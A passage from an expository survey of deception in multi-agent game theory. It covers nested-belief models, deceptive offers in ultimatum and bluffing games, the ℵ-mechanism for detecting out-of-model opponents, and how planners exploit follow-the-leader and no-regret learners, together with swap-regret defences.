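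Their main example has two agents facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty, and each listener hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, both listen, and the first hears a growl on the left. Its belief rises to 0.85. It does not know what the other agent heard, but it can calculate that the other also heard a growl on the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.745 to the other agent's belief being 0.85, and 0.255 to it being 0.15. This is a nested belief, and it changes with every observation either agent makes.

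Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's beliefs. An agent can influence those beliefs only by doing something the other will observe, so any deception in this framework works by supplying evidence that the target will misread.

### Why an agent cannot model a deeper one

Nested beliefs could go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start from the lowest level and stop at a chosen depth. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), the journal version of their work on cognitive hierarchies, Alon, Barnby and colleagues number the depths from −1. A depth −1 agent reacts to events without modelling its opponent. A depth 0 agent infers which type of depth −1 agent it faces. A depth 1 agent predicts how a depth 0 agent's beliefs will change, and so on.

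An agent of depth k cannot represent an opponent of depth k + 1, because that opponent's type contains a complete model of the agent. If two agents, A and B, could each model the other completely, then to predict B's action, A would have to work out what B predicts A will do, which depends on A's prediction of B, and the calculation would never finish. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this difficulty to the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Equilibrium analysis avoids the regress by assuming that each player is right about the other's policy.

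The restriction explains how a target can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be systematically wrong. A depth 0 target considers only depth −1 types, so it in effect gives a depth 1 deceiver's true type a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each observation, so no amount of evidence can raise it. The result that evidence never lowers the expected belief in the truth does not apply here, because it assumes that the target considers the truth possible.

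### How a misleading action pays off

A deceiver's action affects its total payoff in two ways. One is immediate, as when a generous offer costs money. The other comes later, through the target's beliefs, and Alon and colleagues write it as a product of three rates of change:

later effect = (change in target's belief from a change in deceiver's policy) × (change in target's policy from a change in its belief) × (change in deceiver's later payoff from a change in target's policy).

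The deceiver will accept an immediate loss if the later gain is larger. If any of the three factors is zero, there is no later gain. A factor is zero, for instance, when the target is already certain of the deceiver's type, or when its best response is the same whatever it believes.

The formula resembles those used in opponent shaping, except that here the target's policy changes only because its beliefs do.

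### Passing for a random sender

Alon and colleagues apply this to a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing that round.

The receiver has depth 0 and knows three types of depth −1 sender. One picks each offer uniformly at random. The other two have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, and value an accepted offer a at 1 − a − threshold. A threshold sender starts with a low offer. If the receiver refuses, the sender offers more next time, and if the receiver accepts, the sender never offers more than that again. The receiver's best policy against a threshold sender is to refuse low offers until the sender will not offer more. A random sender's next offer does not depend on whether the receiver refuses, so the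 receiver should accept every offer from it.

This gives a depth 1 sender a reason to look random. It has one of the two thresholds, but it can simulate how the receiver will interpret each offer. All the agents choose their actions with a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. With the paper's temperature of 0.1, which sets how much randomness there is, a threshold sender's first offer a has a probability proportional to

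exp((1 − a − threshold) / 0.1).

The threshold multiplies every offer's weight by the same number, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. Both threshold senders therefore make a first offer of 0.5 with a probability of about 0.0043. A random sender makes it with probability 1/11, or about 0.091. If the receiver starts out thinking the three types equally likely, its belief in "random" after an offer of 0.5 is

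0.091 / (0.091 + 0.0043 + 0.0043) ≈ 0.91.

The same calculation gives the effect of other opening offers.

| First offer | Probability if random | Probability for each threshold type | Belief in "random" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.233 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0043 | 0.91 |

These figures assume that a threshold sender can offer exactly zero. The paper's formula for that sender's permitted offers seems to exclude zero. If so, an offer of 0.5 would raise the belief to about 0.80.

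In the simulations, the deeper sender opened with a relatively high offer and then cut its offers sharply. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 gives up 0.4 by opening with 0.5 instead of 0.1. It recovers this loss the first time it can later offer 0.1 to a receiver that would otherwise have held out for 0.5, and it has eleven rounds to do so.

The low offers do not immediately reveal the sender's type, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as any other amount. They are still more typical of a threshold sender, so they partly offset the first offer's evidence that the sender is random. In the reported runs, that evidence was strong enough that the receiver considered "random" the most likely type throughout the game. On average, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept about 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept about 70% more.

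The deceiver had favourable conditions. It knew the receiver's list of possible types, initial beliefs and even softmax temperature. The list also included a type that ignores refusals, an ideal disguise for a deceiver that wants the receiver to stop refusing. Alon and colleagues point out that a different disguise would work if the receiver treated some other type better than the deceiver's own. But how much a deceiver can gain in such a model depends heavily on which types the modeller puts on the receiver's list.

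The receiver also manipulates simpler senders. When it refuses an offer it would be willing to accept, a depth −1 threshold sender raises its next offer. Alon and colleagues count this as deception too, but they put "false beliefs" in quotation marks because a depth −1 sender has no model of the receiver and so can't hold false beliefs about it.

### Bluffing about which game is being played

In the ultimatum game, both players can gain. To see whether the same thing happens when one player's gain is the other's loss, Alon and colleagues simulate a game between a row player and a column player. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which stays the same for 12 rounds. An informed row player knows which table applies, and the column player never does. Each round, the row player chooses a row and the column player chooses a column at the same time. The entries below are the row player's payoffs,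 and the column player gets the negative of each.

| Row | Game 1: left, middle, right | Game 2: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

A depth −1 row player assumes that the column player picks at random. In game 1 it expects a payoff of 2 from the top row and 2/3 from the bottom row, so it nearly always plays top. In game 2 the expected payoffs are swapped, so it plays bottom. A depth 0 column player can therefore infer the game from the row player's choice. It answers top with the middle column and bottom with the left column, which leaves the row player with a payoff of 0.

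A depth 1 row player in game 1 plays bottom to make the column player think they are playing game 2. The column player then picks left, which gives the row player 4 points in game 1. Neither player sees its payoffs until the end, so the column player cannot detect the trick from its losses. The two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average, close to the 8-point difference in a round where the trick works perfectly.

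A depth 2 column player expects this trick. When it sees bottom, it infers game 1 and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2. The row player's model of its opponent fails here in the same way as a deceived target's model does. Because that model contains only depth 0 column players, the row player cannot work out what has gone wrong. It attributes the strange choices to softmax randomness and keeps losing.

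### Feigned interest

In the buyer and seller study, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), the target stops trusting a signal instead of decoding it. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and consumes it, receiving a payoff equal to the fruit's value minus the distance to it. A seller who knows the distances but not the values watches this choice and then prices both fruits. The buyer then purchases one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

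A depth −1 buyer evaluates each purchase separately. Because of the fixed sums, it prefers the apple exactly when the apple's value is greater than its distance. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charge just under 8.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. For simplicity, this example ignores the randomness in the buyer's choices. If the buyer honestly takes the orange, it gains 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. A depth 0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges 9 for it, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

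If the buyer takes the apple instead, it loses 0.5, but the seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1. With all values from 1 to 10 equally likely, the seller earns the most on average by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer buys the orange for 4.75 and gains 4.75, for a total of 4.25 over both stages. Taking the unwanted apple costs the buyer 1 in the first stage but saves it 4.25 on the orange.

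A depth 1 buyer behaves like this when one fruit is very close, because feigning interest then requires little travel. When the apple is farther away, the buyer distorts its choices more subtly. At a distance of 7, a naive buyer is equally likely to choose either fruit when it values the apple at 7, but the depth 1 buyer is equally likely to do so only when it values the apple at about 7.5. The seller therefore overestimates how much the buyer likes oranges and charges it less for apples.

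A depth 2 seller knows that a depth 1 buyer always takes a fruit that is very close, so it learns nothing from that choice and prices the two fruits equally. In the example, it charges 5 for the orange instead of 4.75. Its beliefs are still uninformative, though no longer false, so it recovers little of the difference between 4.75 and the 9 it could have charged an honest buyer. If the buyer takes the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as very strong evidence of a preference.

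A depth 3 buyer therefore has few new ways to deceive the seller. It behaves much like a depth 1 buyer, because the seller would overcharge it for the fruit it likes if it stopped feigning interest. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like this one. The seller can learn from only one of the buyer's choices, so a longer game might allow more deception.

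### Detecting an opponent that fits no known type

A target that cannot reason more deeply can still notice that something is wrong. Bayes' rule compares the types on the target's list only with each other, so the best of three bad explanations can end up with a probability near 1. Alon and colleagues propose a defence, the ℵ-mechanism (aleph), that checks whether each explanation is good in its own right. In the ultimatum game, it works as follows in every round.

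1. For each type it knows, the target simulates 200 ways the game could have gone so far against an opponent of that type.
2. It tests the opponent's behaviour. It compresses the actual sequence of actions with the file-compression program gzip, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones, and compares the result with the compressed simulated sequences. If the actual sequence is unusually repetitive or unusually varied for a type, that type fails.
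3. It tests its own reward. It adds up what it has received and compares the total with the totals in the simulated games. A type fails if the actual total is unusually low or high.
4. It crosses out every type that has failed either test. A crossed-out type never returns, because the target assumes that opponents do not change type during a game.
5. If any type is left, the target goes on acting on its beliefs. If none is left, it concludes that its opponent is outside its model and switches to a defensive policy.

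δ sets how strict the behaviour test is, and ω does the same for the reward test. Higher values make the tests stricter. At 0.1, a type passes if the result falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations, while at 0.3 the range narrows to between the 30th and 70th.

The defensive policy depends on the game. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the target plays the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer for the rest of the game, which economists call a grim trigger. This also hurts the target, but it is meant as a threat. An opponent that reasons more deeply than the target can simulate it, including its tests, and will see that blatant deception would end the opponent's own income.

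The target can use the tests without understanding the deceiver's plan. A deceiver that copied a known type perfectly would pass them all, but the target is already playing its best response to that type. To gain more than the type would, the deceiver has to depart from the type's behaviour at some point or leave the target with less than the type would have.

### What the defence gains and costs

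Deceivers in the ultimatum game adapted to the defence by posing as random senders more convincingly. The reward test prevented them from making only low offers, and the behaviour test made it risky to repeat the same offer. Alon and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to game it. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept up the disguise until doing so would have required unprofitable offers. It then set off the alarm and ended the exchange. The disguise was barely worthwhile for a sender with a threshold of 0.5, which took part only when the tests were loose.

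With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. This ratio can overstate the defence's benefit because it can fall even when both players earn less, so the receiver's own reward is more informative. Alon and colleagues measured that reward for all 25 combinations of five δ values and five ω values, running each combination with 50 random seeds (a caption in the paper gives 20).

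| Sender | Receiver's average reward per round without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 with loose tests, less with strict ones |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 for most settings, about 0.2 for the best |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only with both settings at 0.1 |

No setting was best against all three senders. Some also backfired badly against the low-threshold deceiver, reducing the receiver's reward by more than half.

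The losses against random senders come from false alarms. The probability of wrongly ending the game with a random sender stayed below 0.5 with both settings at 0.1, but rose almost to 1 with high settings. This is largely a result of the design, since a test that accepts only the middle 80% of simulated results will reject up to a fifth of genuine ones at each check, and one that accepts the middle 40% will reject up to three fifths. The target repeats both tests every round and never reinstates a type, so the errors accumulate. Early false alarms came mostly from the behaviour test and later ones from the reward test.

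Against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, the defence gains the receiver at most about 0.1 per round, but against a random sender it loses the receiver at least about 0.1. By these figures, a receiver that meets only these two would need to meet the deceiver at least half the time to gain overall. A milder response than permanent refusal would change that balance. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a probability that the observed behaviour fits the model, and adjusting the settings through learning.

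The defence did better in the row and column game, where the defensive policy sacrifices less reward. Alon and colleagues gave it to the depth 1 row player, whose own deception had failed and who had been losing to a depth 2 column player. The payoffs are hidden until the end, so only the behaviour test could work. The row player used a simpler version of that test, which compares how often the opponent chooses each column with how often a known type would. Once the test detected a mismatch, the row player switched to the row with the better worst case. In game 1 that is the top row, which never gives less than 0, while the bottom row can give −2. The column player's best response is the middle column, which gives both players 0, so the defence protected the row player in this example.

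An alarm can go off without any deception, because it shows only that the opponent does not fit the target's model. The target may have the wrong idea of how an honest partner behaves, or the partner may act more erratically than expected. An unexpectedly generous partner can also fail the reward test, unless the target sets it to react only to low rewards. Reasoning too deeply about a partner can cause false suspicion even without an alarm. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards because of it.

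### How much extra depth helps

The first increases in depth seem to matter most. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, using repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their zero-order agents expect an opponent to repeat its past choices and do not attribute goals or beliefs to it. A first-order agent assumes that its opponent reasons this way. If the agent has mostly played rock, it expects the opponent to play paper, so it plays scissors. This numbering differs from that of Alon and colleagues, whose depth 0 agents already infer their opponent's type.

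Each agent played an opponent one order below it. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat their opponents. Third-order agents won by only a small margin, and lost on average in some cases where they learned quickly and their opponents learned slowly. Fourth-order agents had no further advantage, and whichever agent learned faster tended to win.

De Weerd and colleagues tested whether deeper agents gain little in rock-paper-scissors because they run out of new predictions. The game allows only three predictions of the opponent's next move, so they also used a version with five actions, each beaten by exactly one other. The third-order agents still had only a small advantage, so the number of actions does not explain the limit. The gains also depend on the opponent being predictable, because in all of these games a player that chooses completely at random averages zero however deeply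 its opponent reasons.

de Weerd and colleagues also let their agents learn which order of reasoning predicts an opponent best. An agent becomes more confident in a higher order only when that order predicts correctly and every lower order was wrong. This makes it less likely to overestimate its opponent. The agents in the buyer and seller study have no such safeguard, because each assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it. A depth 2 seller that met an honest depth −1 buyer would therefore discount perfectly good information.

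Deeper reasoning can help much more in other settings. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) studies negotiations in which neither side fully knows the other's interests. First-order reasoning helped only a little, while second-order reasoning helped a great deal because it let agents reason about how to communicate what they wanted.

The benefit of theory of mind also depends on how predictable the environment is. de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, used Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to reach a goal. Two players each make an offer to a third, who accepts the better offer or rejects both. When the board and goals stayed the same, trading against a zero-order competitor gained a zero-order agent 14.8 points and a first-order agent 16.8.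 When everything changed each round, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0.

The second comparison partly reflects how weak the simpler agent was. It learned separately for each board, and with 5 colours on 25 squares it would almost never see the same board twice. A simple agent that could generalize between boards might have done much better. Second- and third-order reasoning improved results further when the competitor could also reason about others, but fourth-order reasoning did not.

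Deeper reasoning did not always benefit the players who used it. On the unchanging board, two competing zero-order agents gained 15.0 points each, and the player who chose between their offers gained 21.4. When both competitors were second-order agents, they gained only 14.4 each, while the player choosing between them gained 28.1. Each competitor expected the other to make a generous offer and so made a more generous one itself. A researcher who tests second-order agents only against opponents that reason less deeply would miss this effect.

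These results have influenced how other researchers build deceptive agents. For example, *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to second-order beliefs, citing the small benefit of deeper reasoning. People do not seem to reason very deeply either. de Weerd and colleagues cite one estimate that people average 1.5 steps of such reasoning in one-off games, and another nearer 0.5.

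### The cost of planning at depth

Deeper nesting also requires more computation. To predict an opponent, an agent has to solve the opponent's decision problem for each model it considers possible, and each of those models contains further models. With M models at each level and l levels, the number of POMDPs to solve grows like M to the power l. With three models at each level, there are 9 problems at two levels and 81 at four. Even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly over an unlimited time horizon.

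Most programs therefore approximate the calculations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaces exact calculations with random samples. The deceptive senders in the ultimatum game also plan by sampling and playing out many possible continuations of the game.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the model of the other agent. It predicts that agent's behaviour as if everyone could see the state of the world, which takes an amount of computation that grows only linearly with the planning horizon and the reasoning depth. It then plans its own agent's actions under uncertainty, and can solve the whole problem in polynomial time. The approximation is good when the other agent's sensing and control are accurate. It is less suitable for studying deception, because a deceiver that assumes its target can see everything will overlook opportunities to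 exploit what the target cannot see.

### Nested reasoning without an explicit model

In an interactive POMDP, the programmer decides how deeply an agent reasons and which types it considers. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have no preset list of types, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour what they think of a partner. *Mind or Message?* (2026) does this with simulated negotiations where the partner's real preferences and the best possible deal are known exactly. After 160 negotiations, the researchers froze the transcripts and asked 2,880 test questions, each changing one factor and keeping the rest of the evidence the same.

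The agents almost always reached an agreement, but they lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. They were better at predicting their partner's stated beliefs than at working out the hidden facts those beliefs were about. Their estimates of a partner's preferences shifted when their own stake changed, even though nothing about the partner had. Changing the partner's tone or status had much less effect.

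An agent like this could be wrong about its partner without anyone deceiving it, which complicates the use of the ℵ-mechanism. The mechanism compares the agent's partner with simulations of honest partners, so those simulations must be accurate. If the agent's own interests distort them, an honest partner may look suspicious, or a deceiver may look normal.

Another approach is to write the limits on reasoning into a formal logic, as *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* does for agents that may lie. An agent lies when it states something it believes to be false so that another agent will believe it.

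## Exploiting an opponent that predicts from past play

Some targets predict that an opponent will keep acting as it has so far, without modeling its goals, and choose the best response to that prediction. Many standard learning algorithms work this way, and a deceiver can mislead them by controlling the history of play they learn from.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure deception by what a player earns beyond its Stackelberg value. They study targets they call count-based learners, which respond only to how many times the opponent has played each action, regardless of order. The simplest example adds up what each of its own actions would have earned against all the opponent's past moves and plays the action with the highest total. They call this rule empirical risk minimization, though game theorists usually call it follow-the-leader. According to Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning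 Algorithms* (2026), the rule is optimal when the payoffs in every round are drawn independently from the same distribution. An opponent that plans ahead breaks that assumption.

### Ten rounds against follow-the-leader

In one of Ahmadi's games, the deceiver chooses a or b, and the target chooses a, b or c. The target gains 1 by matching the deceiver's action and loses 1 by playing the opposite one. Action c always gives the target a small payoff, set here at 0.01. The deceiver's payoff is listed first.

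| Deceiver's action | Target plays a | Target plays b | Target plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.01 |
| b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

Suppose the deceiver alternates b, a, b, a, and the target settles ties by taking the leftmost action.

| Round | Target's scores for a, b, c | Target plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0.01 | b | a | 1 |
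| 3 | 0, 0, 0.02 | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 0.03 | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.04 | c | b | 0 |

The pattern of rounds 4 and 5 then repeats, so the deceiver earns 1 in rounds 6, 8 and 10 as well, for a total of 6. Whenever b is ahead in the record, the target plays b, and the deceiver switches to a. If the deceiver had announced a policy instead, the target would have matched the more likely action, or played c if both were equally likely. The best announced policy therefore earns 0, and the bonus is 6. The target loses about 6, although it could have made a small profit by playing c throughout.

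### How large the bonus can be

In this game, the deceiver gains another point every two rounds, so the bonus grows in proportion to the game's length, even though no single payoff exceeds 1.

If payoffs can be large, the bonus has no upper limit. Ahmadi and colleagues give the deceiver a third action, c, which wins 1,000 (an arbitrarily large number in their version) from the target if the target also plays c, and otherwise pays both players nothing. The deceiver plays b, then a, then c. The target infers from the first two rounds that c is safe, so it plays c in the third and loses 1,000. The deceiver can earn 1,009 over ten rounds. An announced policy would earn less than 0.1 in total, because the target would avoid c unless the announced chance of the deceiver playing c were tiny.

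In other games, the deceiver gets no bonus. If one of the target's actions is best for it whatever the deceiver does, the target will always play that action, regardless of past play.

A deceiver also cannot rely on greedy play, which means choosing the best response to the target's next move and ignoring later rounds. In the following game, the target again breaks ties by taking the leftmost action.

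| Deceiver's action | Target plays a | Target plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b | 1, 1.01 | 10, 0 |

Action b always gives the deceiver a higher payoff than a, so a greedy player chooses b every time. The target learns to play a, and the greedy player gets a total of 10 over ten rounds. A player that alternates between a and b, starting with a, gets nothing in the odd rounds. But each a makes b the target's best response to past play again, so the player gets 10 in the next round, for a total of 50.

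Repeating a short sequence works well in both of these games, but Ahmadi and colleagues construct others where it fails. In a two-action version, one of the deceiver's actions raises a score by 2 and the other lowers it by 3, and the target makes its exploitable mistake only when the score is exactly zero. The deceiver must play the first action three times and the second twice before it can exploit the mistake. With four actions and the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, it needs 12,901 rounds and can exploit the mistake only once.

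### Computing the deceiver's best sequence

Trying every sequence is hopeless in a long game, since even two actions give 2 to the power T sequences over T rounds. But the order of past moves does not affect a count-based target, so the deceiver needs to remember only the best way of reaching each set of counts. Ahmadi and colleagues use this in a dynamic program, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones:

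Let V(counts) be the highest total payoff the exploiter can earn by playing each action the number of times recorded in the counts. If its last action was i, the earlier counts had one fewer i, and its total is at most V(earlier counts) plus the payoff of i against the target's response to those earlier counts. V(counts) is the largest such sum over all possible last actions.

In the ten-round game, for example, the deceiver can play one a and one b in two orders. Playing a and then b earns −1 + 1 = 0, while b and then a earns 1 + 1 = 2. The program stores the 2 and discards the other order. For two actions and 100 rounds, it needs about 5,000 entries. With ten actions it would need about 47 trillion, so the method suits games with few actions.

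If the target remembers only the last m rounds, the order of moves matters again, because the oldest move drops out of memory each round. The program then stores the best total for every sequence of the last m moves. Computation time grows linearly with the length of the game but exponentially with m.

For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees at least half the best possible total, provided that no payoff to the deceiver is negative. It divides the game into blocks of m rounds. The best sequence must earn at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, so the deceiver can earn nothing in the others and still meet the guarantee. The deceiver uses one block to fill the target's memory with a chosen record and the next to profit from it, then repeats the pair. For a fixed number of actions, the computing time grows only polynomially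 with m. When the memory is short and the game very long, another of their algorithms finds the repeating cycle with the highest average payoff. Its total falls short of the best possible by an amount that does not depend on the game's length.

All of this assumes that the deceiver knows the target's rule. If it knows only that the rule is one of several candidates, each with memory m, it may need many rounds to identify a target that randomizes. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore prepare a fill-then-profit sequence for each candidate and treat choosing among them as a bandit problem, in which a player must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The deceiver earns at least half the optimum, minus a loss from learning that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Their proof requires a "blank" action that gives both players a payoff of zero, so that playing it m times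 clears the target's memory.

### Why no general method is likely

Finding a good sequence of actions is NP-hard when the opponent plays follow-the-leader with unlimited memory and the game has many actions. An efficient method for every such game would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) had already ruled out efficient algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the optimum, unless that belief is wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the result to zero-sum games and to much rougher approximations, showing that even guaranteeing 1% of the best total is NP-hard.

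The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each of the deceiver's actions sets one variable to true or false, and the target keeps a score for every variable and every clause. The target takes an action that brings it a very large loss only if the deceiver has set each variable exactly once and satisfied every clause, so the deceiver has to solve the puzzle to find the profitable sequence of actions.

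This hardness result gives a target only weak protection, because it concerns worst-case games, the trap's payoff has to grow with the size of the puzzle, and a deceiver can profit from a strategy that is far from optimal. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games remain hard when the payoffs are integers that grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games against a target that used follow-the-leader. They drew every payoff uniformly between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general ones, where it stayed low. It rose with the number of actions only in zero-sum games, but grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both types. They suggest that general games often contain outcomes that suit both players, which a player can reach by announcing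 its policy. In zero-sum games, extra actions make it more likely that the deceiver has a very good reply to the target's next action.

### Targets with a no-regret guarantee

Follow-the-leader is easy to exploit partly because it is deterministic. Hartline gives a short proof that every deterministic learner has this problem. An opponent that can predict the learner's next action can set the reward for that action to 0 and the reward for every other action to 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

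Randomized algorithms can do better. A learner is "no-regret" if its average loss per round, relative to the best single action in hindsight, shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. A standard example is multiplicative weights, where each action's probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the target in the ten-round game weights each action by exp(0.1 × score). After the deceiver plays b, the target's probability for b exceeds its probability for a by less than 7 percentage points. Switching to a then earns the deceiver about 0.067 instead of 1, and its total over the ten rounds is about 0.33 instead of 6.

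This protection holds in all zero-sum games, because whatever the deceiver gains, the target loses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the deceiver's average gain per round over the Stackelberg value approaches zero as the number of rounds increases. The total gain can still grow. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) identifies two sources of this gain for a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. A deceiver that never changes its policy gains while the target is still trying bad actions, which takes longer if the target learns slowly. A deceiver that alternates gains from the target's adjustments, which are larger if the target learns fast. The target's best compromise between slow and fast learning leaves the deceiver a total gain of the order of the square root of the number of rounds, or about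 100 units over 10,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

This gain can persist when the target's record of past play is noisy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use the example of a goalkeeper who learns from imperfect reports of where a penalty taker has kicked. Under standard conditions, the kicker can still gain on the order of the square root of T without seeing the errors in those reports, provided she knows how the goalkeeper responds on average and can profit from that response.

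A no-regret target may lose much more in games that are not zero-sum. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, where 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| Deceiver's action | Target plays Left | Target plays Middle | Target plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver wants the target to play Right while it plays Bottom, but it cannot get this by announcing a policy, and its Stackelberg value is 0. If it played Bottom more than half the time, the target would choose Middle, and if it played Bottom half the time or less, no reply by the target would earn the deceiver more than 0 on average.

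In a simple case, the target uses follow-the-leader, and the deceiver plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the target's scores for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0, so it is playing Left. Once the deceiver switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after about 50 rounds. Middle is now the target's best reply, but its score is still about −450 and does not catch up with Right's until the end of the game. The target therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the deceiver earns about 900 points.

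The target finishes with −1, while its best single action would have earned 0, so its regret is only 1, which is small by the no-regret standard. Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against every "mean-based" learner, one that rarely plays an action whose score is far behind the best. Multiplicative weights is one such learner. As the small number shrinks, the deceiver's average approaches 1 per round.

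Planning such exploitation can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner in general games with many actions. Letting the deceiver randomize does not help. Planning is much easier in zero-sum games, where greedy best responses fall short of the best sequence by no more than the target's total regret against its best single action, which is small for a no-regret learner. This doesn't contradict Ahmadi's hardness result for zero-sum games, because that result concerns follow-the-leader, which is not a no-regret learner.

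### Learning rules that prevent exploitation

The target in Deng's game could have noticed its mistake by looking only at the rounds in which it played Right. The deceiver played Bottom in all of them, so playing Middle instead would have earned the target one point each time, or about 450 in total. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing what a learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with the best single substitute for that action. For a no-swap-regret learner, this loss also shrinks to zero on average.

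Deng and colleagues prove that no deceiver can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in the long run. Low swap regret means that, in the rounds where the target played Right, Right was close to a best response to the deceiver's average behaviour. But the deceiver could have announced that average as its policy, so it cannot have earned much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument covers every other action. In practice, as Hartline explains, a learner that switches to Right starts a fresh record for the rounds in which it plays Right. That record excludes the 500 old rounds of Top, so it soon favours Middle.

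Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a target with only two actions, a and b. The target could have replaced a with b, replaced b with a, or exchanged the two, and the regret from exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary for a learner that nobody can exploit in any ordinary two-player game. If an algorithm can suffer a total swap regret of R, a deceiver can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value in some game. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that no other algorithm does better than a low-swap-regret algorithm in the long run against every possible opponent, a property that some classic no-regret algorithms lack.

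The defence may take effect slowly. In Hartline's example, the target loses only 0.01 by choosing the action that gives the deceiver 1, so an average swap regret of just 0.005 lets the deceiver earn 0.5 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0. The known guarantees also weaken as the number of actions grows. When the target has private information, such as how much it values an item for sale, running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value is not enough. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger condition that is enough, but their algorithm for meeting it becomes impractical when the private information can take many values.

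Deng and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a player can always secure nearly its Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows by counterexample that the player can end up with less against two such learners.

### A target that learns only from its own payoffs

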